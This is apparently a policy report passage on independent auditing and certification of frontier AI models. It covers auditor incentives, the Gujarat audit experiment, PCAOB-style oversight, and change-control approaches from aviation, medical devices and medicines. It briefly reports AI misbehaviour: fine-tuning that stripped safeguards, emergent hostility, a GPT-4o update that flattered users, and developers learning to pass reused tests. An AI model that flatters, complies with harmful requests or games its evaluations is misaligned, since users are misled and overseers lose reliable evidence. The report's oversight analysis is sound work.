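Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer, pays Penhale $1 million a year for its audit. If Penhale reports that Larkspur skipped a safety test, Larkspur can hire someone else next year. Other developers will notice too, and Penhale has few potential clients besides AI developers. Penhale can weaken the audit without lying by agreeing to a narrower scope, accepting an explanation it would normally have checked, or calling a serious fault minor.

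Illinois forbids audit fees that depend on the result. That helps, but Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may still expect future work or continued access to depend on a favourable finding. Developers control access as well as money. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says developers may bring in outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This may be efficient, but it lets the company decide when and how closely outsiders examine it.

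Other professions limit how much an auditor can depend on one client, typically to 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's annual fees. An auditor that charged every client the same fee would need at least seven clients to stay below 15 per cent, but only six companies signed the White House accord. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work.

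Many of the people who understand frontier models also own shares in the companies that make them. The paper proposes barring lead auditors from directly owning shares in a company they audit. It would let a developer's recent employees join an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task if requiring a long wait after they leave the developer would exclude too many experts.

### The Gujarat experiment

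Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. The rules included several safeguards that people now propose for AI. The state certified audit teams and made them requalify every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

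*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the system worked badly anyway. Plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as $200. This was less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that some auditors didn't take them.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, they changed four things:

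1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, set in advance, that covered the measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent agency made surprise visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the agency's.

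The agency also took readings at a sample of the other plants, where 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, often just below it. Under the new arrangement the share of false passes was 23 percentage points lower, a fall of 80 per cent. Auditors who worked for both groups of plants at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new arrangement, so the improvement came from their incentives rather than from hiring better people.

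The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. This modest drop came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

The researchers introduced all four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They did find some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself.

### What carries over to a handful of AI companies

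The most useful result for AI is probably that auditors under Gujarat's old system filed false reports even though they held certificates, had relevant degrees and had to rotate between clients. Accrediting AI auditors could also produce skilled auditors with strong incentives to be lenient with their clients.

Central payment would be fairly easy to copy, since a few large companies could pay a levy into a common fund. Random assignment would be harder. It works best with many interchangeable auditors, but perhaps only two or three could test whether a model can help someone develop biological weapons. It might be better for an official to choose the most suitable auditor, which would still take the choice away from the developer.

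It would also make more sense to re-check a random part of every audit than to choose whole audits at random. If Penhale made 300 attempts to get a model to carry out a cyberattack, for example, another laboratory could repeat 60 of them on the same version of the model. If an agency instead re-checked each of six companies' yearly audits with a probability of 20 per cent, it would repeat about one audit a year and have a 26 per cent chance (0.8⁶) of repeating none.

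Paying AI auditors for accuracy would be risky today. Competent laboratories can get different scores from the same model, as the government institutes did, so a bonus for matching a second laboratory could penalize honest work. Some findings, such as whether engineers felt free to object to a release, have no second measurement to compare them with.

Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. A bad AI audit has much weaker consequences, both in Illinois and under the White House accord. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, argues more generally that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

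### How the United States supervises financial auditors

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. The year before, it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its five members, and exactly two must be current or former certified accountants, so the profession never has a majority. Listed companies and brokers must pay a levy that funds the board.

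Any firm, American or foreign, that audits a company listed in the United States must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Every year the board inspects firms with more than 100 such clients, and it inspects most others at least every three years. Its inspectors reopen selected audits and check whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion. The board can fine a firm, bar individuals or withdraw a registration. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million, its largest penalty up to then, after widespread cheating on internal training tests.

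In 2023, the board's inspectors found that the auditor had gathered too little evidence to support its opinion in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed. The share fell to 39 per cent in 2024, and was 20 per cent for the American practices of the four largest firms. The board picks many audits for their riskiness, so these figures are not estimates for all audits, and a poorly supported opinion can still be right. Even so, the figures are sobering, because this field has had two decades of inspections and has agreed accounting rules, while AI has nothing comparable to those rules yet.

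Some evidence suggests that inspections help. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors in countries that admitted the board's inspectors with those in countries that didn't. Auditors the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail or had weak internal controls.

China kept American audit inspectors out for more than a decade. It let them in in 2022, after Congress had threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. The inspectors then found serious shortcomings in seven of the first eight audits they reviewed in mainland China and Hong Kong. A national regulator can thus oversee foreign auditors, but only if the auditors' clients badly need access to its country's market. The FAA's ratings of foreign aviation authorities work for the same reason.

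The 2002 reform moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of independent directors, but the company still pays the auditor. The reform also didn't require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former SEC chairmen supported this. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

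### Three designs for AI

#### An auditor of auditors

The NTIA, a US agency that advises on technology policy, collected suggestions in *Financial Assurance* for AI oversight boards modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Brundage and colleagues develop the idea further, proposing a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. A government would give final approval to the standards. To test the quality of an audit, the non-profit could have a second auditor repeat it with the same access as the first.

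The accreditation would have tiers. Everyone would need a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and specialists could add endorsements in areas such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. Penhale might hold the cybersecurity endorsement and hire another firm for the biological tests, while remaining responsible for the whole audit. This would improve on ISO/IEC 42006, which doesn't require skill in testing for dangerous abilities. The *Position Statement* from interface asks the EU's AI Office to accredit evaluators.

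Brundage and colleagues are less definite about payment. They say it would be preferable to move away from auditors' direct dependence on their clients before the market grows much further, and they call for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Without that change, their system would have the same weakness as Gujarat's original audit system, although with much better inspection.

#### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

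The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) comes closest to the Gujarat reform. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from industry and assign auditors to audits, while the government directly oversees the auditing firms. The fees would also support new auditing firms. Because the clearinghouse would assign the auditors, a developer could no longer drop one for writing an unwelcome report.

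The industry fees would be optional, however, whereas the plants in Gujarat had no choice. Careful developers might join while careless ones stayed out, unless large customers or the government refused to buy from companies outside the scheme.

The Federation prefers supervised private auditors partly because it believes recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced the independence and expertise of federal agencies. This worry is reasonable, but it also applies to a federal clearinghouse. An administration could help a favoured company, or harm an unpopular one, by choosing its auditor.

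Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that an independent non-profit run a fund for assessors. Assessors would have to show that they have experience attacking AI systems to find weaknesses and that their own security is good. The fund would change who pays assessors without giving the government control of the money.

#### Testing by the government

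Governments can also employ the auditors. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine American oversight systems, including those for aircraft, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where the information was sensitive, the checks were expensive, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. Aviation officials, for example, help design audits, collect evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only check the auditors.

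The paper concludes that public bodies should be directly involved in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms under public oversight could examine a company's management and security, and run tests that need only ordinary access. In large jurisdictions, public bodies might need hundreds of staff for their share of the work.

The paper acknowledges that the comparison shows how governments usually divide the work, not whether the division is effective. Aviation is also an awkward model because the FAA delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing. But the need to protect sensitive information is a strong argument for public testers, because a government can give cleared staff access to dangerous biological knowledge that it would never let a private auditor hold.

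Government testers have conflicts of interest too, since their government may want its own AI companies to beat foreign rivals. Governments can support testing without doing all of it. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the US standards agency would provide exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. Private auditors would benefit from tests that developers hadn't already seen.

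| Design | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor of auditors | The developer, unless the rules change | The developer, unless the rules change | Auditors still want to please clients |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Industry, through optional fees | Careless developers can stay out |
| Government testing | The government | Taxpayers, possibly with industry fees | Needs many scarce experts and is open to political pressure |

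The designs fit together fairly well. A government institute could run the most sensitive tests, a clearinghouse could assign private auditors for everything else, and a separate overseer could inspect both kinds of work. The overseer's separation matters because a clearinghouse would be reluctant to expose a bad auditor it had picked.

### Would the audits examine the right things?

An independent auditor can still do a useless audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) sets out eight conditions for effective assessment and warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. These warnings are useful for evaluating all three designs.

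CDT cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools as an example of poor scope, and the law appears to have been too narrow to change much. Employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software, and when Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024, they found published audits from only 18. A clearinghouse could avoid this problem by setting the scope of each audit itself. To prevent it, an overseer that only inspected finished audits would have to be willing to fault auditors for accepting contracts that were too narrow.

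Government testers may be the worst at covering neglected harms, because they are likely to concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks. CDT has noted that the industry's proposals also deal mostly with catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights. One auditor doesn't have to cover every harm, but an audit report should clearly list the harms that nobody examined.

The danger that audits will protect companies is greatest when an audit brings legal benefits. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom describes the system it campaigns for, in which licensed organisations compete to verify AI systems and developers that opt in gain "legal clarity". Like the original version of California's SB 813, this system would tempt developers to look for a lenient verifier. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving developers broad legal protection in return for a shallow audit would leave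 almost everyone worse off.

None of the designs settles what happens after a bad result. Stein and colleagues come closest, recommending that governments link audits to enforcement and that developers commit in advance to specific actions for specific results. For example, Larkspur might promise to delay a release if testers succeeded in more than one attack in 1,000, which would leave it much less room to argue about what the result meant.

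### Are there enough qualified people?

AI auditing probably lacks the people and resources for demanding audits of every frontier developer. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) reported concerns about a shortage of evaluators, and of money, data and computing power for them. The field has grown since then, but from a small base. In Fathom's *Congressional Briefing*, Miles Brundage showed how few resources AI assurance has by comparing it with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which has several hundred employees.

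To find more auditors, Brundage and colleagues suggest training graduate students and academics, many of whom have the technical skills and could use the income. They also propose mixed teams, in which an accounting firm might examine records while a specialist laboratory tests the model. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, likewise argues that technical testers and traditional auditors can both contribute, but that neither is automatically qualified to assess a whole AI system.

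Legal risk could further reduce the supply of auditors. A small auditor might decline to audit the most dangerous systems because a developer could sue over a critical report that lowered the developer's share price. Brundage and colleagues therefore want limited legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow accepted practice.

A shortage of auditors is a reason to count them before setting a deadline, but not to lower standards. Europe failed to do this count for medical devices. Brundage and colleagues recommend public reports on audit capacity and quality at least every quarter. Legislators could use these reports to judge how many audits they could realistically require.

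### Small auditors and critical ones

Accreditation costs money and takes time. A new firm may also need experience to get accredited and accreditation to get experience. Large accounting firms would cope easily, but a four-person laboratory that is unusually good at breaking safeguards might not.

The tiered scheme partly addresses this by letting unaccredited people do limited technical work on an audit. A clearinghouse could go further by pairing new firms with established ones. Governments could also require full accreditation only for audits that the law relies on and leave other testing open to anyone.

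Critical researchers need a different kind of protection, because a developer is unlikely to invite them to test its systems and can suspend their accounts if their tests break its terms of service. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to retaliate against researchers who test in good faith and disclose problems responsibly. Accreditation cannot replace this promise, because some of the most useful findings will come from people whom companies would not hire and officials would not think to assign.

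### Capture, and who gains from the rules

An overseer can become too close to the industry it supervises, which economists call capture. The PCAOB has had this problem. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG hired people from the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review. KPMG staff then reviewed the paperwork for some of those audits again. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019 over this and a separate cheating scandal.

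Brundage and colleagues would give people from outside the AI and auditing industries a significant share of the seats on the overseer's board. They would also have several governments appoint the board's members, and would fund the overseer from several sources. Waiting periods before staff could move between the overseer, the auditors and the developers would also help, but would make it harder to recruit from such a small field.

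Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer for long periods, raise the same concern. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI supports a federal bill that would introduce them. Johnson (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California's governor had asked an expert group whether to require them. They would see far more than a visiting auditor, and American regulators already place staff inside nuclear plants and the biggest banks. But evaluators who work alongside a developer's engineers for years may come to share their views, so evaluators should rotate and someone other than the developer should pay them.

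Audit firms are also lobbying for rules. Desai, who heads the certifier Schellman, wants to fill the gaps in the White House accord with minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and, where appropriate, accreditation. Desai's article discloses that Schellman, which certified Anthropic's AI management system, sells accredited AI assurance. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an opinion piece linked to the certifier A-LIGN, argues that a credible market would stop bad auditors from undercutting good ones.

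Both firms would profit from such rules, but their financial interest doesn't make them wrong. In Gujarat, for example, competition pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing it. Johnson reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have also signed a letter asking for standards for independent evaluators. Many of them, though, presumably hope to do the work as well.

Legislators should look at which rules established firms ask for, because a firm that already holds an accreditation can burden only its rivals by having it made mandatory. CDT has warned of such "regulatory moats". Rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing methods, by contrast, burden every auditor. A fairer entry requirement would be a test that established firms might fail, such as a proficiency test in which auditors must find a capability hidden in an AI model. A small laboratory could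 pass it without a long list of clients, and a large certifier that failed would have to hire better testers.

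## How can a certificate stay valid when models change every few weeks?

A certificate for one version of an AI model is weak evidence about the next, and in late 2026 the next version may be only weeks away. A certifier can test each version before release, which delays the release, or certify something that lasts longer than a model, such as the developer's procedure for making changes. Regulators of aircraft, medical devices and medicines do some of both. Their rules mostly rely on telling important changes from unimportant ones in advance. This is hard with AI, because a little extra training or a few lines of instructions can greatly alter a model's behaviour.

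### What developers change

Developers can alter at least six things that affect an audit's findings:

- the model, when a new one replaces it;
- its training, for example when the developer trains it further to improve its coding;
- its safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with weapons;
- its instructions, the text that the developer puts in front of every conversation;
- its tools, such as a web browser or permission to run commands on a computer;
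- its users, as when a model that only selected customers could use becomes available to everyone.

New users don't make a model more capable, but some of them may want to misuse it.

A certificate for Google's Gemini 4 Neon would need to specify how much the model thinks before answering, a setting that users choose and that can affect its performance. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives the model's score on a test involving visual reasoning as 33.4 per cent at the "high" setting but only 28.0 per cent at "xhigh", the setting that produced its best overall result.

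### How fast new models arrived in 2026

The Google dates below come from Constantin's *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026). Most of the other dates come from *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

| Models | Release dates in 2026 | Days between releases |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 4 | Argon 30 September, Carbon 10 November, Hydrogen 12 November, Neon 18 November | 41, 2, 6 |
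| Anthropic's Claude Opus | 4.8 on 28 May, 5 on 24 July, 5.5 on 22 September | 57, 60 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 series | Astra 3 September, Sol and Luna 22 September, 6.2 Astra and 6.2 Sol by 17 November | 19, about 56 |

The Chinese article counts 14 flagship models released by Anthropic and OpenAI between 1 January and 22 September, or one every 19 days. Ten Chinese developers released at least 28 more. Smaller models are also released frequently. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash came out three weeks after 3.7 Flash.

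Companies sell several models side by side, so a model can remain available after the next one is released. Google, for example, offers Neon as a middle option between Hydrogen and Carbon. But Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app, where Argon had lasted seven weeks. Many customers switch quickly too. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models had a half-life of six weeks in data from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, and that most traffic went to models less than two months old. Vercel's customers are mostly software developers, who can probably change models more easily than a hospital can.

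The pace may increase further. Anthropic's average gap between models fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 days from July to late September. The Chinese article links the shorter gap to AI's growing role in building its successors. It cites Anthropic's estimate that the share of AI research and development work Claude could lead by itself rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August.

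### How much of the time is the current version certified?

Suppose an audit takes *a* weeks, starts on the day a version comes out, and covers only that version. If the developer replaces the version after *T* weeks, customers use it without a certificate for the first *a* weeks and with one for the rest:

share of time certified = max(0, 1 − *a* ÷ *T*)

When the audit takes at least as long as the version lasts, the certificate arrives too late and the share is zero. The table uses three audit lengths, the longest being the four months that Penhale, the invented auditor, spent at Larkspur.

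| Length of audit | Versions last 26 weeks | Versions last 8 weeks | Versions last 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 96% | 88% | 50% |
| 4 weeks | 85% | 50% | 0% |
| 17 weeks | 35% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic has recently released a new Claude Opus model about every eight weeks. If each model then took four weeks to audit, the newest one would be uncertified about half the time.

The formula assumes that every version lasts equally long, that an auditor is always free to start, that every version passes, and that the developer changes nothing else in the meantime. The last assumption is the least realistic. The formula also measures time instead of use, so if customers rush to a new model in its first few weeks, the certified share of their use will be lower than the certified share of time.

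An average gap can mislead when releases are irregular. Google's four Gemini 4 releases came 16 days apart on average, so the formula gives zero for a 28-day audit. But if each model had replaced the one before, Argon would have been certified for the last 13 of its 41 days, or 27 per cent of the 49-day period.

#### Auditing before release

An auditor who starts before release can reduce or eliminate the time a model is in use without a certificate. If an audit takes *a* weeks, each version lasts *T* weeks, and the developer holds back a finished model for the first *b* weeks of the audit, the certified share becomes 1 − (*a* − *b*) ÷ *T*, as long as *a* is less than *T*. With a four-week audit and versions that last eight weeks, a two-week delay raises the share from 50 to 75 per cent, and a four-week delay raises it to 100. With the four-week delay, the developer can still release a model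 every eight weeks, but each one reaches customers four weeks later. If the developer finishes a model every two weeks, the auditor needs two teams working at once.

Delaying a release has drawbacks besides lost sales. The new version may fix a dangerous flaw in the one people are already using, and the developer's own staff may use the new version while the public waits. The auditor could avoid some of the delay by testing an unfinished model, but if the developer then trains the model further, the findings may not apply to the released version.

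Slower development would also help. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. Krywko reported that Amodei also proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. The slowdown would lengthen *T*, and evaluators who already knew the company's systems could shorten *a*. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei published the proposal, so it would be unwise to design a certificate around a slowdown that hasn't happened.

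### Major and minor changes to aircraft

A type certificate, the approval of an aircraft design, stays in force while the manufacturer changes the design. American and European rules allow this by sorting changes by their effect. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operating characteristics or anything else that matters to airworthiness. Every other change is major. If a change is so extensive that the authority would have to investigate almost the whole design again, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate.

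In Europe, manufacturers do much of the sorting into minor and major changes themselves. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, approves a manufacturer's design organisation after checking its staff and procedures, which must include an independent check of whether each design meets the rules. The organisation can then classify changes and approve minor ones, and EASA can also allow it to approve certain kinds of major change. EASA continues to inspect the organisation, which needs EASA's approval for significant changes to its design procedures.

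The Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA approved as an amendment to the original 737's type certificate, shows the danger of this approach. Boeing changed only one number on paper when it let the MCAS software move the tail's stabiliser further, but the change made the software far more dangerous.

### Change plans for medical devices

The FDA has traditionally judged a medical device at one point in time and expected it to stay largely the same. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that significant changes generally require a follow-up application. That process is too slow for software that its maker wants to retrain often. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found a median review time of 162 days for the AI devices authorised in 2024. If a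 device changed twice a year and each new version were reviewed for that long after release, the version in use would be approved only 11 per cent of the time. In practice the maker has to wait for approval before releasing a new version, so patients would get each improvement months late.

The FDA proposed change plans in 2019 to deal with this, and its current rules are in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts:

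1. a description of the changes the maker intends to make;
2. a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them;
3. an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If the maker follows the plan exactly, it can then introduce the changes without a new application, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in a summary for the law firm Ballard Spahr. Besides retraining, *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) lists compatibility with new scanners, a different model architecture and slight adaptations of the intended use as changes a plan can cover.

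Fibresolve, an AI system that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring, has gone through such an update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease it identifies) and specificity (the share without the disease it correctly clears). The developers kept each patient's data in either the training set or the test set, not both. They also had to confirm that the new version did no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

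Few makers use change plans so far. Almarie and colleagues found one in the public summaries of 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7 per cent. The figure is probably low partly because the FDA didn't finalise its guidance until that December, and the researchers suspect that makers were also unsure how to use the plans. In a later research letter, Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that most makers of AI devices still went without one, which they called a "missed opportunity" (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). These counts don't show how many makers with a plan have ever updated a device under it.

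### Agreed protocols for medicines

Drug makers change suppliers, equipment and batch sizes throughout a product's life. In 2019 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on technical guidelines, adopted a common approach to such changes, called Q12. The company and the regulator first agree on the "established conditions", the manufacturing details needed to assure quality. Depending on the risk, the company must either report a change to these details or get approval for it. It handles other changes through its own quality system.

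A company that expects to make a particular change can also propose a protocol for it in advance:

1. The company describes the change, the tests it will run and the results that would count as success, and the regulator approves this protocol.
2. When the company is ready to make the change, it runs the tests and sends the regulator the results, usually through a quicker procedure than the change would otherwise need. If the results miss the agreed criteria, the company can't use the protocol.

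In the second step of the medicines approach, the regulator sees evidence about the actual change. Under an FDA device plan, the maker normally keeps that evidence in its own files, where an inspector may look at it later. The medicines approach would suit AI better for changes that could affect dangerous abilities, because a developer can release a new version to millions of people before an inspector's next visit.

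International agreement on Q12 didn't make it immediately usable everywhere. European regulators adopted the guideline but noted that EU law at the time did not provide for established conditions.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk AI system after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the maker did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after they go on sale, the Act exempts changes that the maker decided on in advance and described in the technical documents. This exemption resembles an FDA change plan.

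If a notified body (an outside assessor) issued the certificate, the maker must tell it about any planned change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or just a supplement to the certificate.

A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model can become legally responsible for the result as its provider. Guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025 suggest this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the original is a model with systemic risk and the company can't find out that figure, it should use a third of the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. When the original developer trains the model further, the Commission generally treats the result as the same model.

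The one-third rule is reasonable for assigning legal duties, since it would be absurd to treat every small business that adapts a model as a frontier developer, but it would be a poor test of whether a certificate is still accurate.

### Small changes with large effects

Researchers can make a safe model unsafe with very little training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on just ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, and the model then followed most kinds of harmful instruction. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The new version gave answers hostile to human interests about 20 per cent of the time on selected questions unrelated to code, while the original gave none.

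Both experiments used unusual training data, but ordinary updates have gone wrong too. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The update had done well in automated tests and in trials with users, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. Some of the company's expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. A few months later, xAI attributed antisemitic posts by its chatbot Grok to instructions that had been active for about 16 hours.

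A change can also be modest by every available measure and still make a practical difference. *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026) calls the Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 models of November 2025 incremental improvements. Yet with them, coding agents that had often made mistakes became reliable enough for daily use. A similar step in a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack would matter much more than the model's benchmark scores suggested.

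Most small changes are probably harmless, but developers make many of them. If each change has a 1 per cent chance of affecting something dangerous and a developer makes five a week, the chance that at least one does is 18 per cent after four weeks (1 − 0.99²⁰) and 93 per cent after a year (1 − 0.99²⁶⁰). The 1 per cent is only an illustration, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the real figure.

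### An update to Heron 4

Larkspur's customers complain that its model Heron 4 refuses harmless questions about their own computer networks. Larkspur trains the model further on 5,000 examples of such questions with helpful answers, using less than a thousandth of the computing power used for the original training. It doesn't change the filters, instructions or tools, and calls the result Heron 4.1.

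Penhale had made 300 attempts to get Heron 4 to carry out a cyberattack with its safeguards off, and none succeeded. Unknown to Larkspur, the extra training has raised the success rate on those attacks to 1 in 100 attempts. For simplicity, assume the attempts are independent. The four ways to handle an update like this give quite different results.

### Certifying the developer's change process

Penhale could certify Larkspur's procedure for making changes instead of certifying Heron. EASA's approval of design organisations works like this, and so does the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that Microsoft kept after changing Copilot's default model. The certificate doesn't lapse with each release, so an audit once or twice a year may be enough.

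Under Larkspur's procedure, an update counts as minor if it uses little computing power and adds no tools. Larkspur has to test a minor update with only 50 attempted attacks, and the chance that all 50 fail on Heron 4.1 is 61 per cent (0.99⁵⁰). So Larkspur would probably release the update, having followed its procedure correctly. The certificate would remain valid and true, but a customer couldn't use it to find out whether Heron 4.1 could attack a network.

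Penhale can make this kind of certificate more useful by checking how well the procedure works. It could run the full tests on a random sample of the updates that Larkspur called minor. It could also secretly alter a model before giving it to Larkspur's testers, to see whether they notice. If they miss the change, the procedure is inadequate even if the staff followed every step. Larkspur should also have to record its testers' informal comments, because OpenAI's testers had doubts about GPT-4o that the company's automated tests didn't reflect.

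### Approving a change plan

Larkspur could instead have agreed a change plan with Penhale when Heron 4 got its certificate. The plan might allow updates that train the model further to reduce needless refusals and add no new tools, on condition that 300 new attempted attacks all fail before release. Heron 4.1 is an update of this kind. If attacks on it succeeded 1 time in 100, there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one of the 300 would succeed. Larkspur would then have to fix the update or apply for a full audit.

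The plan works well here because someone anticipated both the change and the danger. But if the extra training had made Heron more willing to help with biological weapons, the cyberattack tests would have missed it. Fibresolve has one job, and two percentages describe most of its performance. A frontier model has thousands of uses, and its developer may not know what the next version will be able to do, so the developer can't write a complete list of tests in advance. Change plans are therefore better suited to stricter filters, cheaper versions of an existing model and narrow retraining than to new flagship models.

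The tests also have to stay secret. If Larkspur used the same 300 attacks for every update, it could learn, even unintentionally, to pass them without making Heron safer. Penhale should hold the tests itself and replace them regularly.

AI systems might do some of the marking, which would save time, but someone would have to check that they mark correctly. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance calls for developers to keep test data separate but sets no standard for validating AI judges. In its 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA suggests retesting modified devices against benchmarks and asks how to evaluate an AI system that supervises another. The paper on clinical AI proposes an independent clinical evaluation whenever an AI judge has selected a change. Penhale could similarly have people check a sample of the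 AI judge's decisions, including some attacks it marked as failures.

### Setting triggers for a new audit

A certificate can list events that require a new audit. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already works roughly like this. Developers that sign it have to update their risk report when they have reason to think their case for a model's safety no longer holds, for example because of further training, new tools or a serious incident. If they are making the change deliberately, they have to finish updating the report before releasing the changed model.

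The difficulty is deciding which events should affect a certificate's validity. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI auditors have no agreed equivalent of the thresholds financial auditors use to decide when an error is large enough to matter.

A reassessment trigger based on computing power would miss the Heron 4.1 update, which used less than a thousandth of the original computing power, far below the EU's one-third threshold for modified models. A trigger based on a model's place in the product range would also be unreliable, since Neon sits below Carbon in Google's range but scored a point higher on Artificial Analysis's index.

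A trigger could instead cover any change to a model's weights. Penhale would then run its 300 attempts on Heron 4.1, with the same 95 per cent chance that at least one would succeed. If this took a week and Larkspur waited for the result, customers would get the update a week late. But if Larkspur retrained Heron every week and didn't wait, the current version would never have a certificate.

It would be more practical to test every change automatically and call in the auditor only when the results move by more than a stated margin. The margin has to be large enough that Penhale isn't investigating random variation every week, but small enough to catch a real change. If two identical models each answer a separate set of 100 questions and get about half of them right, their scores can easily differ by up to 14 percentage points by chance. An auditor could narrow this range by using more questions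 or by giving both models the same ones. For rare but severe behaviour, a single confirmed instance should be enough to trigger an audit.

Some events should trigger an audit regardless of test results. These include a new model, permission for the model to act on other people's computers, the removal of a safeguard, and an incident the previous auditors considered very unlikely.

### Monitoring continuously, with findings that expire

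Brundage and colleagues propose checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors would examine what changes slowly, such as safety culture and how the company decides on releases, once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and incidents would each prompt a review. Software would continuously check what changes fastest, such as a model's behaviour and settings, and alert the auditor to any departure from what was certified.

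Under this proposal, each certificate states the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. When a condition changes materially, the auditor flags or downgrades the certificate until someone reviews the change. Developers should warn auditors of upcoming changes, and auditors should not overreact to them.

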